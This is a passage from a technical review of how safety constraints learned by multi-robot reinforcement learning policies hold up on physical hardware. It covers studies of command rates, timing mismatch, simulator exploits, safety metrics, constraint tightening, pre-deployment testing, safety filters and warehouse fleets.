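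| Commands per second, second layout | 10, 20, 40, 60 and 120 | 20, 40 and 60 |
| Runs at each rate in each layout | 10 | 1 |
| Total runs | 100 | 7, of one minute each |

In the simulator, sending commands more often helped in the harder layout. The robots collected 8.9 parts per run at 10 commands per second and 11.0 at 120, and they drove less for each part they handled. Collisions fell from 0.4 per run to none, but with ten runs at each rate, that drop could be chance. In the easier layout, the robots collected the same number of parts at both rates and never collided.

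On the physical robots, the benefit of a higher command rate largely disappeared. In the first layout, throughput rose when the rate doubled from 20 to 40, then fell again. In the second, it fell slightly as the rate went up. The smallest distance between the robots also shrank as the rate rose from 20 to 60, although the rate had no significant effect on this distance in the simulator.

The only contact in the seven physical runs was a light side touch of one box, during a run in the first layout at 120 commands per second. By the same kind of calculation as before, one contact in seven runs is compatible with a true contact rate of up to 52% per run.

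Old sensor readings are part of the explanation. The laser scanners took 34.2 scans per second and the policy issued 120 commands per second, so it issued three or four commands for every scan. But old readings cannot explain everything, because the simulator in this test had the same scan rate. It also had the same speed limit of 0.5 metres per second, and the researchers had added random errors to the robots' measured positions, speeds and distances.

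Abdalwhab and colleagues also blame delays in communication, position estimation and motor control, which the simulator left out or idealised. Delay may have a different effect from random error, because random errors tend to average out when a robot corrects its course more often and a constant delay does not. If two robots drive towards each other, each at 0.5 metres per second, and their policies use positions that are 0.2 seconds old, the robots are 20 centimetres closer than those positions indicate, however often the policies issue commands.

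The evidence for the effect of command rate on hardware is thin. The researchers analysed 63 trips between the machines and the drop-off area, but these came from only six runs, with one run per rate in each layout. A problem that occurred in only one run, such as poor Wi-Fi, would affect all of its trips and could look like an effect of the command rate.

The simulated and physical safety figures also measure different things. The simulation counts near misses as collisions because the circle around each robot has a radius of 50 centimetres, while the physical trial recorded actual contact. Comparing the 1.69 collisions per episode given earlier with one touch in seven minutes therefore does not show that the policy was safer on hardware.

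### Robots that fall out of step

Robots can also fall out of sync with each other. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots*, trained wheeled robots to carry blocks and ramps and build structures with them. In the training simulator, all the robots start and finish their actions together. A physical robot might take a second to drive the length of one block from a standstill, but less if it is already moving. Sequences with turns take longer than straight ones. A robot that is running late finishes its current action before it accepts a new one, while its teammates carry on.

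In the corridor, a manoeuvre that worked in the simulator could fail because of differences in timing. One robot turns into the recess while the other drives forward, and in the simulated grid both moves take one step. If turning takes longer on the real floor, the second robot arrives while the first is still halfway out of the corridor. The policies never encountered this arrangement in training.

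To measure the effect of timing, Zhao and colleagues built a second, more realistic simulator in which the robots don't all act at the same time, as is the case with physical robots. When a team had to build letters out of blocks, its success rate fell from 96.9% in the training simulator to 46.7% in the realistic one. In a contest between two teams, the share of episodes with a winner fell from 72.8% to 43.3%. The realistic simulator also has continuous movement, so timing may not account for the whole drop.

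Both sets of figures come from simulators, although the researchers call this a sim-to-real comparison. They also ran the policies on physical robots and saw some of the same tactics, such as driving into the other team's area to block it, but they did not publish a success rate for those runs. The simulator figures show how fragile learned teamwork can be when timing changes, but they measure success rather than safety. As in Müller's grid, an action mask blocked moves that the researchers considered infeasible or dangerous.

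### Actions that are harmless only in a simulator

A policy can also learn behaviour that is safe in simulation but dangerous in the real world. *Into My Arms* (2026) describes a single robot that learned to move a body from a bed to a wheelchair. The researchers had fixed the wheelchair in place in the simulator, and some policies learned to push hard against it to help place the body. On a real floor, the same push would have tipped the chair over. The researchers removed this behaviour before running the final policy on the robot.

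The robot's motor control also differed from the simulator's. The simulator used an ideal formula to turn joint positions into torques, while the physical robot had its own controller, whose exact equations the researchers did not know. The torques differed substantially even for the same movement, so a policy that stayed within a torque limit in the simulator could exceed it on the robot.

The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) reports that policies can score very well by exploiting errors in the simulator, and that transferring them to a physical robot can endanger the robot and people nearby. A cost budget does not prevent this, because the simulator can assign a cost only to events it can produce. If a simulated wheelchair cannot tip over, a policy that would tip a real one incurs no cost for it in training.

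### Do simulated violations predict real ones?

The Robotarium trial ran with a filter on and the factory trial was small, so neither shows how well a simulated violation rate predicts a physical one. Two studies from 2026 address this question more directly, but each used only one robot.

*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot arm on household tasks. The arm's policies were trained to imitate demonstrations, not with reinforcement learning. They take in camera images and a written instruction and produce arm movements. In the Clutter task, the arm has to pick out an object from among tableware without dropping or toppling anything. In a shortened version of the Cabinet task, it has to open a drawer without knocking over objects in the way.

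The researchers compared three policies on both tasks, first in the scene used in training and then in scenes where they had changed the target object's colour or moved the objects. They ran each of the 12 combinations of policy, task and type of scene 30 times in the simulator and 30 times on the physical arm.

The correlation r between the simulated and physical rates is 1 if the physical rates rise exactly in line with the simulated ones, and 0 if there is no such relationship. For task success, r was 0.91, so the simulator predicted well which combinations would succeed. For safety violations, r was 0.09. The table shows the number of runs with a violation across all three policies.

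| Task and scene | Simulator | Physical arm |
|---|---|---|
| Clutter, training scene | 0 of 90 | 4 of 90 |
| Clutter, changed scenes | 0 of 90 | 53 of 90 |
| Cabinet, training scene | 27 of 90 | 29 of 90 |
| Cabinet, changed scenes | 19 of 90 | 37 of 90 |

In Clutter, the robots broke the rule in more than half of the physical runs in changed scenes, although the simulator had recorded no violations. The simulated results therefore could not be used to predict which combinations would be dangerous on hardware.

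Low simulated rates are only part of the explanation. In Cabinet, the simulator recorded many violations, but the correlation for that task alone is only about 0.02. The simulated counts ranged from 4 to 12 in 30 runs, which is not much more variation than chance would produce if all six combinations were equally dangerous. On the physical arm, the counts ranged from 4 to 21. In the changed scenes, the order of the policies reversed. The policy with the fewest violations in the simulator (4) had the most on the physical arm (19), and the policy with the most in the simulator (9) had the fewest on the arm (4).

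With only 12 combinations, the correlation for violations has a rough 95% interval of about −0.5 to 0.6, so a moderate relationship is still possible. The interval for success is about 0.7 to 0.97, so the difference between the two correlations is unlikely to be due to chance.

Some of the gap may also come from how it was measured. Peng and colleagues matched the physical scenes to the simulated ones only approximately. A program checked whether the robots followed the rule in the simulator, but a human operator judged the physical runs, so a stricter or more lenient operator would change the counts.

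The simulator reproduced some kinds of unsafe behaviour. One policy knocked over an object before opening the drawer, both in simulation and on physical robots. A simulated test can therefore reveal a type of failure worth fixing even when it gives a poor estimate of how often that failure will happen.

### A steady safety rate and more collisions

The other single-robot study seems at first to reach the opposite conclusion. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a simulated wheeled robot to drive to a goal among eight cylindrical obstacles. Its constraint applies to the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, which makes it more sensitive to rare, dangerous episodes than a limit on the overall average. The study then ran the policy for 500 trials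 on a different model of robot, in a laboratory laid out like the simulated arena.

| Measure | Simulator | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Runs with a collision | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| Safety rate, all runs | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Safety rate, successful runs | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Safety rate, runs with a collision | 94.4% | 91.0% |

The safety rate barely changed, and the researchers conclude that the policy kept its safety margins on the physical robot. But collisions became almost five times as common, and 8% of 500 trials is about 40 collisions. The two results are compatible because the safety rate does not count collisions. He and colleagues calculate it after the runs in four steps:

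1. Take each state that the robot passed through.
2. Calculate the range of actions the policy could have chosen if its observations had been slightly wrong, by up to 0.01.
3. Pick nine actions from that range, including the extremes, and use a simple model of the robot's motion to predict where each would take it before the next command.
4. Count the state as safe if none of the nine would bring the robot within 0.4 metres of an obstacle.

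The safety rate is the share of states that pass this test. Most states in any run are far from an obstacle, including most states in a run that ends in a collision. On the physical robot, 91% of the states in such runs counted as safe. If all runs were equally long and the 2% that timed out were as safe as the successful ones, the overall rate would be

0.92 × 99.9% + 0.08 × 91.0% ≈ 99.2%,

which matches the published figure. The runs with a collision became less safe on hardware and more common, but a small improvement in the other runs was enough to hide this.

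In the simulated comparison with other algorithms, the safety rate stayed high even when collisions were frequent. Across all seven algorithms, collision rates ranged from 1.7% to 36%, while safety rates stayed between 94.1% and 99.1%. SAC-Lagrangian had a collision in 36% of its runs and still had a safety rate of 94.3%.

The test also checks only one command ahead and uses a motion model without delays. A late response can put a robot on a collision course over several steps, even though each step passes the test. He et al. attribute the lower success rate on hardware to sensor noise and delays in the robot's response.

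Actual unsafe events were more common on hardware than in the simulator in both single-robot studies. The share of runs with a violation rose from 13% to 34% in Peng and colleagues' trials of a robot arm, and the share with a collision rose from 1.7% to 8.0% in He and colleagues' trials of a wheeled robot. The tasks may explain why the arm had so many more violations than the wheeled robot had collisions. The arm has to reach among objects that it could topple with an error of a few centimetres. The wheeled robot learned to stay at least half a metre from obstacles, so it could come 10 centimetres closer than that before the simulator counted a collision.

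The studies also differ in what they show about using a simulator to choose a policy. In their hardware tests, He and colleagues studied one training method at length, so their figures show how far its collision rate rose but not whether the simulator would rank several methods correctly. Peng and colleagues' correlation measures only whether the rates rise and fall together. If every combination had exactly twice as many violations on hardware as in the simulator, r would be 1, and a developer could still use the simulator to pick the safest policy. In Peng and colleagues' trials, simulator results did not predict the number of violations or which policy would have the fewest.

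## Methods for keeping a constraint valid on hardware

Peng and colleagues' trials with a robot arm showed that a policy can obey a safety rule in the simulator but often break it on hardware. Engineers can try to prevent this before deployment by training under more varied conditions or stricter rules, or they can correct the robot's actions while it runs. All of these methods depend on assumptions about the size and source of the error, and most of the hardware trials used only one robot.

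### Varying the physics and the team

The noise that Jain and colleagues added to their robots' actions is a simple form of domain randomisation. *Decentralized Navigation of a Cable-Towed Load using Quadrupedal Robot Team via MARL* (2025) describes a fuller version for four-legged robots that tow a load together. The simulator varies the friction, load weight, cable length and motor gains (how strongly a joint motor corrects an error) between episodes. It also adds noise to the measured positions and places the load, robots and obstacles at random. A path-finding program then checks that the load can reach the goal.

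A policy trained without this variety can perform as well in simulation and still fail on hardware. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) compares two policies for a single robot. The policy trained without randomisation survived about as often in simulation as the one trained with it, but on the physical robot it caused strong vibrations and an immediate fall. The simulated test had all noise switched off, so it could not have revealed the problem.

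A simulator can vary the number of robots as well as the physics. In their July 2026 study of drones that carry a load on cables, Choi and colleagues trained one policy with three, four or five drones, picking the number at random for each episode. They modelled each cable as a spring and varied its stiffness from 0.05 to 0.30 newtons per metre, around an estimate of 0.18 for three drones. In contrast, *Learning Multi-Humanoid Pickup and Transport via Decentralized Object-Centric Control* (2026) describes a policy trained with one humanoid robot, then with two, and evaluated on larger teams without further training.

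Neither approach prepares a robot for teammates that behave differently. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this problem with racing drones. In simulation, four drones that had trained together avoided each other almost perfectly because they had settled on compatible racing lines. When each policy raced against copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60% of the race on average before crashing.

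As a remedy, the researchers trained the policy against a changing pool of opponents, which included earlier versions of the policy and drones trained by other methods. Average completion then reached about 90% with four copies of the policy, but fell to 56% with eight, twice the number used in training. On hardware, the drones finished every race of two or three and completed an average of 90.87% of the distance in races of four. There were only three four-drone races, and Geles and colleagues did not fly the other training methods for comparison, so the evidence that varied opponents improve safety comes from simulation. A warehouse that updates the software on half its robots would create a similar mix of old and new versions.

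### Leaving a margin for tracking error

Constraint tightening means training or filtering against a stricter rule than the real one. Choi and colleagues prove how much stricter the rule must be when a robot does not go exactly where its policy sends it.

Ten times per second, the policy gives each drone a waypoint, and a controller on board flies the drone towards it. Let p be the drone's actual position and p_d the waypoint. The proof assumes a known maximum tracking error ε, so that

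‖p − p_d‖ ≤ ε at all times.

It also assumes that the constraint function h changes by at most L for each metre of tracking error. The value of h at the actual position can then exceed its value at the waypoint by at most Lε:

h(actual) ≤ h(planned) + Lε.

The tightened constraint function includes this amount from the start:

h_tight = h + Lε.

If the policy keeps h_tight at or below 0, then h(planned) ≤ −Lε. The previous inequality then gives h(actual) ≤ −Lε + Lε = 0, so the drone obeys the real rule.

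For example, suppose the centre of a drone has to stay at least 9 centimetres from a wall, and ε is 5 centimetres. The distance to the wall changes by at most 1 metre per metre of error, so L is 1. The policy therefore has to choose waypoints at least 14 centimetres from the wall, so that if the drone drifts 5 centimetres towards the wall, it is still at least 9 centimetres away.

The maximum error has to include the error at the moment the waypoint changes. A drone flying at 0.5 metres per second receives each new waypoint about 5 centimetres ahead of the last, so even with perfect control it is about 5 centimetres from its target at that moment.

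The margin between two drones must be larger than the margin between a drone and a wall, because both drones can drift. If each is up to ε off course, the distance between them can shrink by 2ε. But the theorem bounds the change in a drone's observation using only that drone's own tracking error. The proof also treats the planned observation as constant between decisions, although the neighbours and the load keep moving. A complete guarantee for a team would have to account for their movement.

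### How the margin compares with the drones' spacing

The theorem requires a maximum error, but Choi and colleagues report averages. The mean tracking error stayed below 5.8 centimetres in all hardware trials and was between 3 and 5 centimetres in most. A low mean does not rule out large errors during a flight. For example, a drone that is 3 centimetres off course for 95% of a flight and 40 centimetres off for the rest has a mean error of less than 5 centimetres.

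The paper does not compare these errors with the space between the drones, but its figures allow a rough estimate of that space. The drones flew 20 centimetres apart, and the simulator models each as a circle with a radius of 9 centimetres, which leaves a gap of 2 centimetres between the circles.

| Margin added to the 18 cm | Distance the tightened rule requires | Distance flown |
|---|---|---|
| One drone's error of 3 cm | 21 cm | 20 cm |
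| Both drones' errors of 3 cm | 24 cm | 20 cm |
| One drone's error of 5.8 cm | 23.8 cm | 20 cm |
| Both drones' errors of 5.8 cm | 29.6 cm | 20 cm |

The formation therefore breaks the tightened rule in every row, even though the rows use average errors, which cannot exceed the maximum. With the modelled radius, the theorem cannot certify the formation the researchers flew. The drones were not necessarily about to crash, because the modelled circle may be larger than the drone's body, and drones that drift in the same direction keep their distance. The successful flights are evidence that the policy and the controller worked, but they do not confirm the theorem.

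The theorem also assumes that the policy satisfies the tightened constraint at every decision. The researchers shifted each constraint by 0.5 in their experiments but do not relate this number to any tracking error. Their simulated results suggest that the policy sometimes violates its constraints. The safety rate in the next table is the share of drones that met all constraints throughout an episode. The constraints covered each drone's distance from other drones and obstacles, the load's distance from obstacles, and how far a drone strayed from its place above the load. Each row comes from 100 episodes with five drones.

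| Condition | Safety rate |
|---|---|
| No added faults | 76.2% |
| 2% of messages lost | 72.4% |
| Laser-scanner noise of 3 cm | 71.4% |
| 5% of messages lost | 61.4% |
| Laser-scanner noise of 4.5 cm | 52.6% |

Almost a quarter of the drones broke a rule even without added faults. If the drones failed independently, only about 26% of teams would get through an episode without a violation.

Increasing the scanner noise from 3 to 4.5 centimetres lowered the safety rate by almost 19 percentage points. A margin sized for tracking error does not cover scanner noise, because the drone may reach its waypoint exactly and still be too close to an obstacle whose position it measured wrongly.

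On hardware, teams of three drones completed all ten test scenarios, half of which had obstacles in the direct path. Teams of four, five and six also flew two scenarios, and every flight succeeded except one with six drones, in which the load stopped half a metre from its goal. In another trial, a team of five and a team of three carried separate loads through the same space and avoided each other. The paper reports task completion for these flights but no safety rate, so the 76.2% cannot be compared with a hardware result.

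A central computer estimated the drones' positions and gave each drone's policy only the information that the drone would have had locally. This emulates decentralised execution but leaves out the radio delays and separate position errors of drones that sense for themselves. The policy needed no retraining, but the researchers had to multiply its acceleration commands by 15, an adjustment that the simulator had not predicted. They found this factor by experiment.

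### A part missing from the simulator

A margin can also compensate for a known mistake in the simulated robot. Luo, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Neighbor Action Estimation*, trained two robot arms to lift an industrial component by its handles. If the grippers move towards each other they squeeze the component, and if they move apart they can tear it. Training therefore ended an episode whenever the distance between the grippers changed by more than δ:

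h = |d − d₀| − δ,

where d is the current distance and d₀ is the distance at the start. With δ at 2 centimetres, the force on each gripper stayed below 30 newtons in the simulator.

The simulated gripper lacked a coupler, a connecting part that the physical gripper has. A policy that was gentle enough in simulation could therefore squeeze the real component too hard. The researchers continued training the policy for 200,000 steps with δ reduced to 1.5 and 1 centimetres. They tested one kind of policy that controlled both arms together and another that let each arm act without knowing the other's actions. After the extra training, both kinds lifted the real component in about 24 seconds without squeezing or tearing it.

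This is one of the few hardware examples of tightening in which two robots moving together can damage something. It does not show how much the tightening helped, because Luo and colleagues report neither a lift with the original limit nor any forces measured on hardware. They also changed how the arms received commands. The policy issued four commands per second and the arms needed 20, so a program filled in the steps between them, and a separate check rejected abrupt changes. Either measure alone could have prevented damage.

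The researchers did not derive the new limits from the size of the coupler. Mestres and colleagues do derive a margin, but for the error that arises when a learning program estimates a constraint from a limited number of episodes and may therefore judge an unsafe policy to be safe. They prove a bound on the resulting violation that holds with high probability throughout training, and tightening the constraint by that amount removes the violation. Their humanoid and drone experiments do not meet all the assumptions of the proof, including the required number of episodes. Even if they did, the margin would cover only the error from having too few simulated episodes, not the error from a missing coupler.

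### A guarantee based on average error

For some robots, an average tracking error is enough to guarantee a probability of staying safe. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, consider a drone whose policy learns in a simplified model where the drone takes any requested tilt at once. On the full drone, a separate controller has to bring about the tilt, and the expected error e at step t satisfies

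eₜ ≤ q eₜ₋₁ + k mₜ.

Here q is the share of the previous error that remains, mₜ is the expected change in the requested tilt, and k measures how much error such a change causes. If the policy stays safe in the simplified model with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now the permitted chance of a violation, the full drone stays safe for the whole run with probability at least

1 − δ − L(e₀ + kM)/(1 − q).

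M is an upper limit on the sum of the expected changes, and L measures how strongly a tilt error changes the odds of each next position. With δ = 0.01, L = 0.2, q = 0.5, e₀ = 0.05, k = 0.1 and M = 1, the guaranteed probability is 1 − 0.01 − 0.06 = 93%. If a longer run raises M to 10, the guarantee drops to 57%, although the controller is just as good.

This theorem suits random disturbances better than a fixed maximum does, because a rare gust can exceed any limit an engineer chooses. To apply it to the payload drones, researchers would need to know the expected error at each step, estimate L, and extend the proof from one drone to a team. In their drone navigation example, Rabiei and colleagues found that safety after the transfer depended on how quickly and accurately the controller followed the requested tilt.

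### Adding a cost for uncertainty

Domain randomisation usually keeps the average cost across the simulated variants within the budget. The real robot corresponds to one set of conditions, and its cost may be well above that average. If half the simulated floors are dry, with a cost of 0, and half are wet, with a cost of 40, the average of 20 meets a budget of 25, but a robot on a wet floor exceeds it.

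As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, add a cost for actions whose results are uncertain. Their method changes ordinary domain randomisation in four steps:

1. The policy runs in many simulated variants, each with different physics.
2. At every step, the program gives the same state and action to several further variants and records the next state that each predicts.
3. It calculates v, the variance of these predictions summed over all the quantities that describe the state.
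4. It replaces the cost c with c + λv, where λ sets the strength of the penalty, and trains the policy to keep the new total within the original budget.

If three variants predict that a robot will move 48, 50 and 52 centimetres, the variance is 0.0004 square metres. With λ = 500, the action receives an extra penalty of 0.2. If all the variants predict the same distance, the extra penalty is zero.

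The method comes from an upper bound on the real cost:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + [γK/(1 − γ)] × average mismatch.

The mismatch is the distance between the simulated and real predictions of the next state, γ is the discount factor, and K is the most that the expected future cost can change per unit of change in the state. With γ = 0.99, the factor in brackets is 99K, so even small errors at each step can matter. Measuring the mismatch requires data from the real robot, so the method uses disagreement between simulators instead. As and colleagues prove that the real robot stays within its budget if the penalty is at least as large as the last term.

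That condition can fail when all the simulators share a mistake. If every variant of the two-arm simulator lacks the coupler, varying the friction does not make their predictions of the coupler's effect differ, so the variance may be close to zero where the simulator is wrong.

The researchers tested SPiDR in five trials on a remote-controlled race car and ten on a four-legged robot. On both robots, ordinary domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on hardware, while SPiDR met the limit in both settings. The SPiDR car was more cautious but also did its task better, because the other car often overshot its target. The four-legged robot completed all its trials without falling. The trials are few, but they test the effect of tightening the constraint by comparing the two methods directly on hardware, which the payload and two-arm studies do not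 do.

### Pessimism with more than one learner

These guarantees treat everything outside the policy as a fixed environment, which for a robot in a team includes the other robots' policies. Varying friction or motor strength does not show how a partner will behave after its next update, so simulators that all contain the same partner may produce matching predictions that soon become wrong.

Researchers could avoid this by training the team as a single learner and applying the penalty to the joint state of all the robots. The bound would then hold in principle, but K might become very large. In the narrow corridor, a difference of 1 centimetre can decide which robot reaches the recess first. If the robots usually pass safely in one order but often crash in the other, the expected future cost changes sharply over that centimetre. With a penalty large enough to satisfy the theorem, the robots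 might then learn not to enter the corridor at all.

*Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) also argues that interaction between agents amplifies small modelling errors. It uses robust Markov games, in which agents prepare for the worst environment in a set of plausible ones. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the theory of these games as much less complete than the theory of games without this uncertainty. Each player can face a different worst case, and finding a stable set of policies can be computationally intractable even with two players. According to *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026), the data needed for online learning can grow with the number of joint actions,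 which rises exponentially with the number of agents. This work concerns worst-case return, so using it for safety would need a separate limit on worst-case cost.

### Testing a policy before it runs

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, accept that the simulator may be wrong and test each new policy against real data before deploying it. Their method, Dejavu, needs a baseline policy that already works safely:

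1. A program trains a candidate policy in simulation, starting from the baseline.
2. The real system keeps running the baseline and records its states, actions and costs.
3. The program reweights these records to estimate what the candidate would have cost. If the baseline turns left with probability 0.5 and the candidate with probability 0.8, a recorded left turn gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The weights multiply over successive steps.
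4. It calculates an upper limit on the candidate's average cost that holds with high probability, however often it checks the data.
5. If this limit is within the budget, the candidate becomes the new baseline. Otherwise the old policy stays, and the records remain available for testing the next candidate.

Repeated testing would normally make a mistake more likely, so the method divides a total permitted chance of error among the tests. In the simplest version, the first test gets 1/2 of the total, the second 1/6, the third 1/12 and so on. These shares never add up to more than the total, however many tests are run.

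The guarantee limits the probability of ever deploying a policy whose average cost exceeds the budget. In the experiments, this limit was 10%, including 2.5 percentage points for the chance that the first policy was unsafe. Because the guarantee applies to average cost, a certified policy may still crash in some episodes. A poor simulator does not weaken the guarantee, but the candidate policies it produces need more real data to pass, or never pass.

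Tangri and Calliess ran Dejavu 20 times on each of three single-agent tasks. They used a second simulator as the "production" environment and deliberately made the training simulator too optimistic. Dejavu met its guarantee and earned more reward than SPiDR, which also stayed safe but needed a penalty tuned for each environment. The data limit was 10 million production steps on two of the tasks. A robot that acts 20 times per second would need about 139 hours to record that many steps, but it could do its normal work meanwhile.

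The proof assumes that episodes are independent and that the real environment does not change. The second assumption fails if another robot in the environment is also learning. Suppose two robots meet at a doorway, each decides independently whether to go or wait, and they collide if both go. The constraint allows collisions in at most 10% of encounters.

| Policies in use | A goes | B goes | Collisions |
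|---|---|---|---|
| Both baselines | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| A's candidate with B's baseline | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| A's baseline with B's candidate | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Both candidates | 90% | 90% | 81% |

With enough data, each candidate passes its own test because the recorded encounters are with a cautious partner. If the operator deploys both candidates at once, the robots collide in 81% of encounters. Updating one robot at a time and collecting new data before testing the next candidate would prevent this, because B's candidate would then fail its test.

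The operator could also test both candidates as one joint policy, but this needs far more data. Each candidate is nine times as likely as its baseline to go, so a recorded encounter in which both went gets a weight of 9 × 9 = 81. Three such encounters in one episode give that episode a weight of about 530,000, so a few rare episodes would dominate the estimate.

### Filters added at deployment

Engineers can also add a safety filter to a finished policy without retraining it. *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) tests one on a humanoid robot with 19 joints. The policy proposes joint positions 40 times per second, and a standard formula converts them into torques. The filter runs 400 times per second and searches for nearby commands that respect limits on joint position, speed and torque and keep the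 robot's parts from hitting each other. It works with accelerations because a motor cannot change a joint's position or speed instantly.

The filter needs a model of the robot, and the mass in the manufacturer's model was off by more than 8 kilograms. The researchers corrected part of this error by hand. They also added a component that compares the robot's expected and measured motion and treats the difference as an unknown force.

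An error in the model weakens the filter's condition. Suppose h can rise faster than the filter expects by at most d:

dh/dt ≤ −αh + d.

The right-hand side reaches zero when h = d/α, so a robot that starts safe can exceed its limit by almost that much. In the earlier example of two robots that must stay 0.2 metres apart, α was 1 per second. If they approach each other 0.05 metres per second faster than commanded, they can come within about 0.15 metres. Tightening the constraint again, by setting the filter's minimum distance to 0.25 metres, would keep them at least 0.2 metres apart. A larger α also reduces the violation, but the robots then brake later and harder.

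Muraccioli and colleagues tried two versions of the filter. One stays close to the policy's torques, and the other stays close to the accelerations those torques should produce. The table gives violations per second on the physical robot.

| Limit | Policy alone | Filter based on torque | Filter based on acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
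| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Contact between body parts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

On the physical robot, the torque-based filter cut violations by 92%, almost entirely by reducing torque violations. Joint-speed violations fell by about a quarter with one version and rose by about a quarter with the other. In simulation, the policy alone had 3.14 violations per second, and both filters eliminated them all. The filter therefore helped on hardware, as the simulation had predicted, but the physical robot still broke a limit about 0.8 times per second, which the simulation had not predicted. The researchers suggest that the filter's estimate of unknown forces lags when a foot hits the ground.

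The policy had already learned to respect torque limits through a safe-learning method, so the trial also shows that a filter can correct violations that remain after such training. The filter cannot make every situation safe. In 200 simulated trials with aggressive speed commands, the unfiltered robot always exceeded a joint limit or hit itself, after a median of 2.59 seconds. With the filter, it lasted about 3 seconds before falling in every trial. On uneven ground, the filter's optimization problem sometimes had no solution, and the controller had to damp the joints or use the policy's own commands with a cap on torque.

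All these limits protect the robot's own body. A humanoid can stay within its joint limits as it falls and still land on a person or another robot. To prevent collisions between robots, the filter would also need a minimum distance and an estimate of how the other robot will move. If the other robot is still learning, d has to cover its future behaviour as well as errors in the physical model, and a value of d measured before that robot's next update may be too small afterwards.

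## From laboratory trials to working fleets

Most of the hardware trials described so far took place in rooms where researchers controlled the layout and knew who was present. A working fleet runs every day, with changing loads and worn parts, often among people busy with other tasks. How well a laboratory result applies to such a fleet depends partly on what the learned policy controls there and on what other equipment can override it to stop a robot.

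### How far multi-robot learning has got

Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, grade learned robot controllers by the conditions in which researchers have validated them.

| Level | Conditions |
|---|---|
| 0 | Simulation only |
| 1 | Limited laboratory conditions |
| 2 | Diverse laboratory conditions |
| 3 | Real operations within narrow limits |
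| 4 | Diverse, representative real operations |
| 5 | Commercial products |

By these definitions, Liu and Li's warehouse grid is at level 0, and Abdalwhab and colleagues' mock factory is at about level 1. A high level means only that a method has worked outside the laboratory, not that it is safe. The grading is partly subjective because many papers describe just one physical trial.

Of the skills robots learn through reinforcement learning, walking has come furthest toward commercial use. Several companies report using reinforcement learning to help control commercial four-legged robots. Tang and colleagues point out that the dynamics of walking and navigation on the ground are relatively stable and easy to simulate, which helps policies transfer to real robots without further training.

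Robot teams are further behind. The survey found successes mostly in collision avoidance among ground robots, and the best methods were limited to cooperative teams whose members share the same reward, actions and observations. A hospital fleet of delivery carts and cleaning robots would not fit that description. Some of the surveyed systems switch from the learned policy to a conventional controller in difficult situations. An earlier review, *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teams* (Wang, Damani and colleagues, 2022), likewise found that most physical demonstrations concerned motion and path planning.

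Abdalwhab and colleagues made a similar assessment in September 2026, but they cite the 2024 survey for it, so it is not independent evidence that nothing had changed. Operators' accounts are a better guide to later practice.

### What warehouse fleets use

*DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, describes one of the largest uses of learning in a fleet. Amazon has deployed more than a million robots, and the paper presents four models that predict how robots will move across a warehouse floor. The most accurate model predicts a robot's next action from the recent movements of that robot and its surroundings, including the 30 nearest robots. It learned by imitating about 5 million robot-hours of recorded behavior rather than by trial and error, and its training used neither a reward nor a safety constraint.

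The researchers tested the models on seven days of data from seven floors that they had left out of training. Each model predicted the next 60 seconds. The best model's estimate of the share of time that robots lose to congestion was off by 3.4%, but its predicted paths were 8.7 metres from the true ones on average, even after the researchers aligned the timing. The model is accurate enough to forecast congestion, but its predicted paths are far too imprecise to prevent collisions between robots.

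To turn predicted actions into movements, the forecasting program makes each robot reserve the floor cells it needs, or wait if another robot has already reserved one. This rule prevents robots from overlapping in the forecasts. It does not describe the safety system on Amazon's floors, and the two accuracy figures do not measure collisions.

According to Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination*, DeepFleet can already help assign tasks and route robots around congestion, which makes the fleet 10% more efficient. The article later calls congestion forecasting the initial use and task assignment a longer-term goal. *Amazon deploys 1 millionth robot, launches new AI foundation model*, in the trade publication Automated Warehouse, reports that Amazon expects a 10% improvement in travel times. In both accounts, the figure concerns efficiency. The learned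 model advises a fleet that runs on known planning algorithms.

Other research applies learning to decisions well above the level of steering. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026) trains a program to choose storage containers and assign them to workstations. Its simulator leaves out low-level physical detail, so it cannot show whether a robot would hit anyone. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Chute Mapping* (2025) applies multi-agent learning to the use of chutes in parcel sorting.

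Companies often rely on algorithms written by human experts to manage warehouse robot traffic, according to MIT News' *AI system keeps warehouse robot traffic running smoothly*. A collision or a bad jam can force a company to close the whole warehouse for hours while staff resolve it. The article describes a learned alternative, which Robohub's *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly* calls "still far away from real-world deployment".

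### A planner with a separate check

AI can also improve a fleet without controlling any robot. *Late Autumn* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes using AI coding agents to rewrite parts of a conventional warehouse planner. The researchers, some of whom work at the warehouse automation company Symbotic, write that operators still use one general planner at many sites because experts cannot tune it for each one.

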